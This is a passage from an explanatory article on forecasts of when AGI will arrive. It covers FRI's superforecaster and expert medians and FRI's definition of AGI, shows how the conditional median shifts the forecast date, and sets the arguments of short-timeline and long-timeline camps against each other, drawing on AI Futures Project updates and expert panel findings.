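| FRI's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by FRI's definition | 2047 |
| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | AGI by FRI's definition | 2050 |

Under FRI's definition, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. FRI asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists.

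The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Under that assumption, the median estimates were a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 percent, in about 2057, so quoting 2050 alone makes the experts' forecast seem several years earlier than it is.

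People who expect AGI soon emphasise that forecasters keep underestimating what AI systems can do. They can point to results on MATH, the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath, and to revenue, where benchmark design can't explain the underestimate. The AI Futures Project, which had announced later dates in February, moved them earlier again in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier still. FRI's experts and superforecasters have also raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, though most individuals changed their answers only a little.

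Those who expect a longer wait reply that benchmark scores are a poor guide to useful work. They can cite driverless cars, the slower programmers in METR's experiment, and experts who still expect decades despite having had every chance to revise their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. It also found that experts disagreed widely, so some expect AGI much sooner or much later than the median. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive if one thinks the remaining skills are unlike anything on the tests.

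So far, short-term accuracy hasn't favoured either side. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast the year's results about equally well. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views about long-term risk. A more direct test comes in 2030, when FRI can resolve its question on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.
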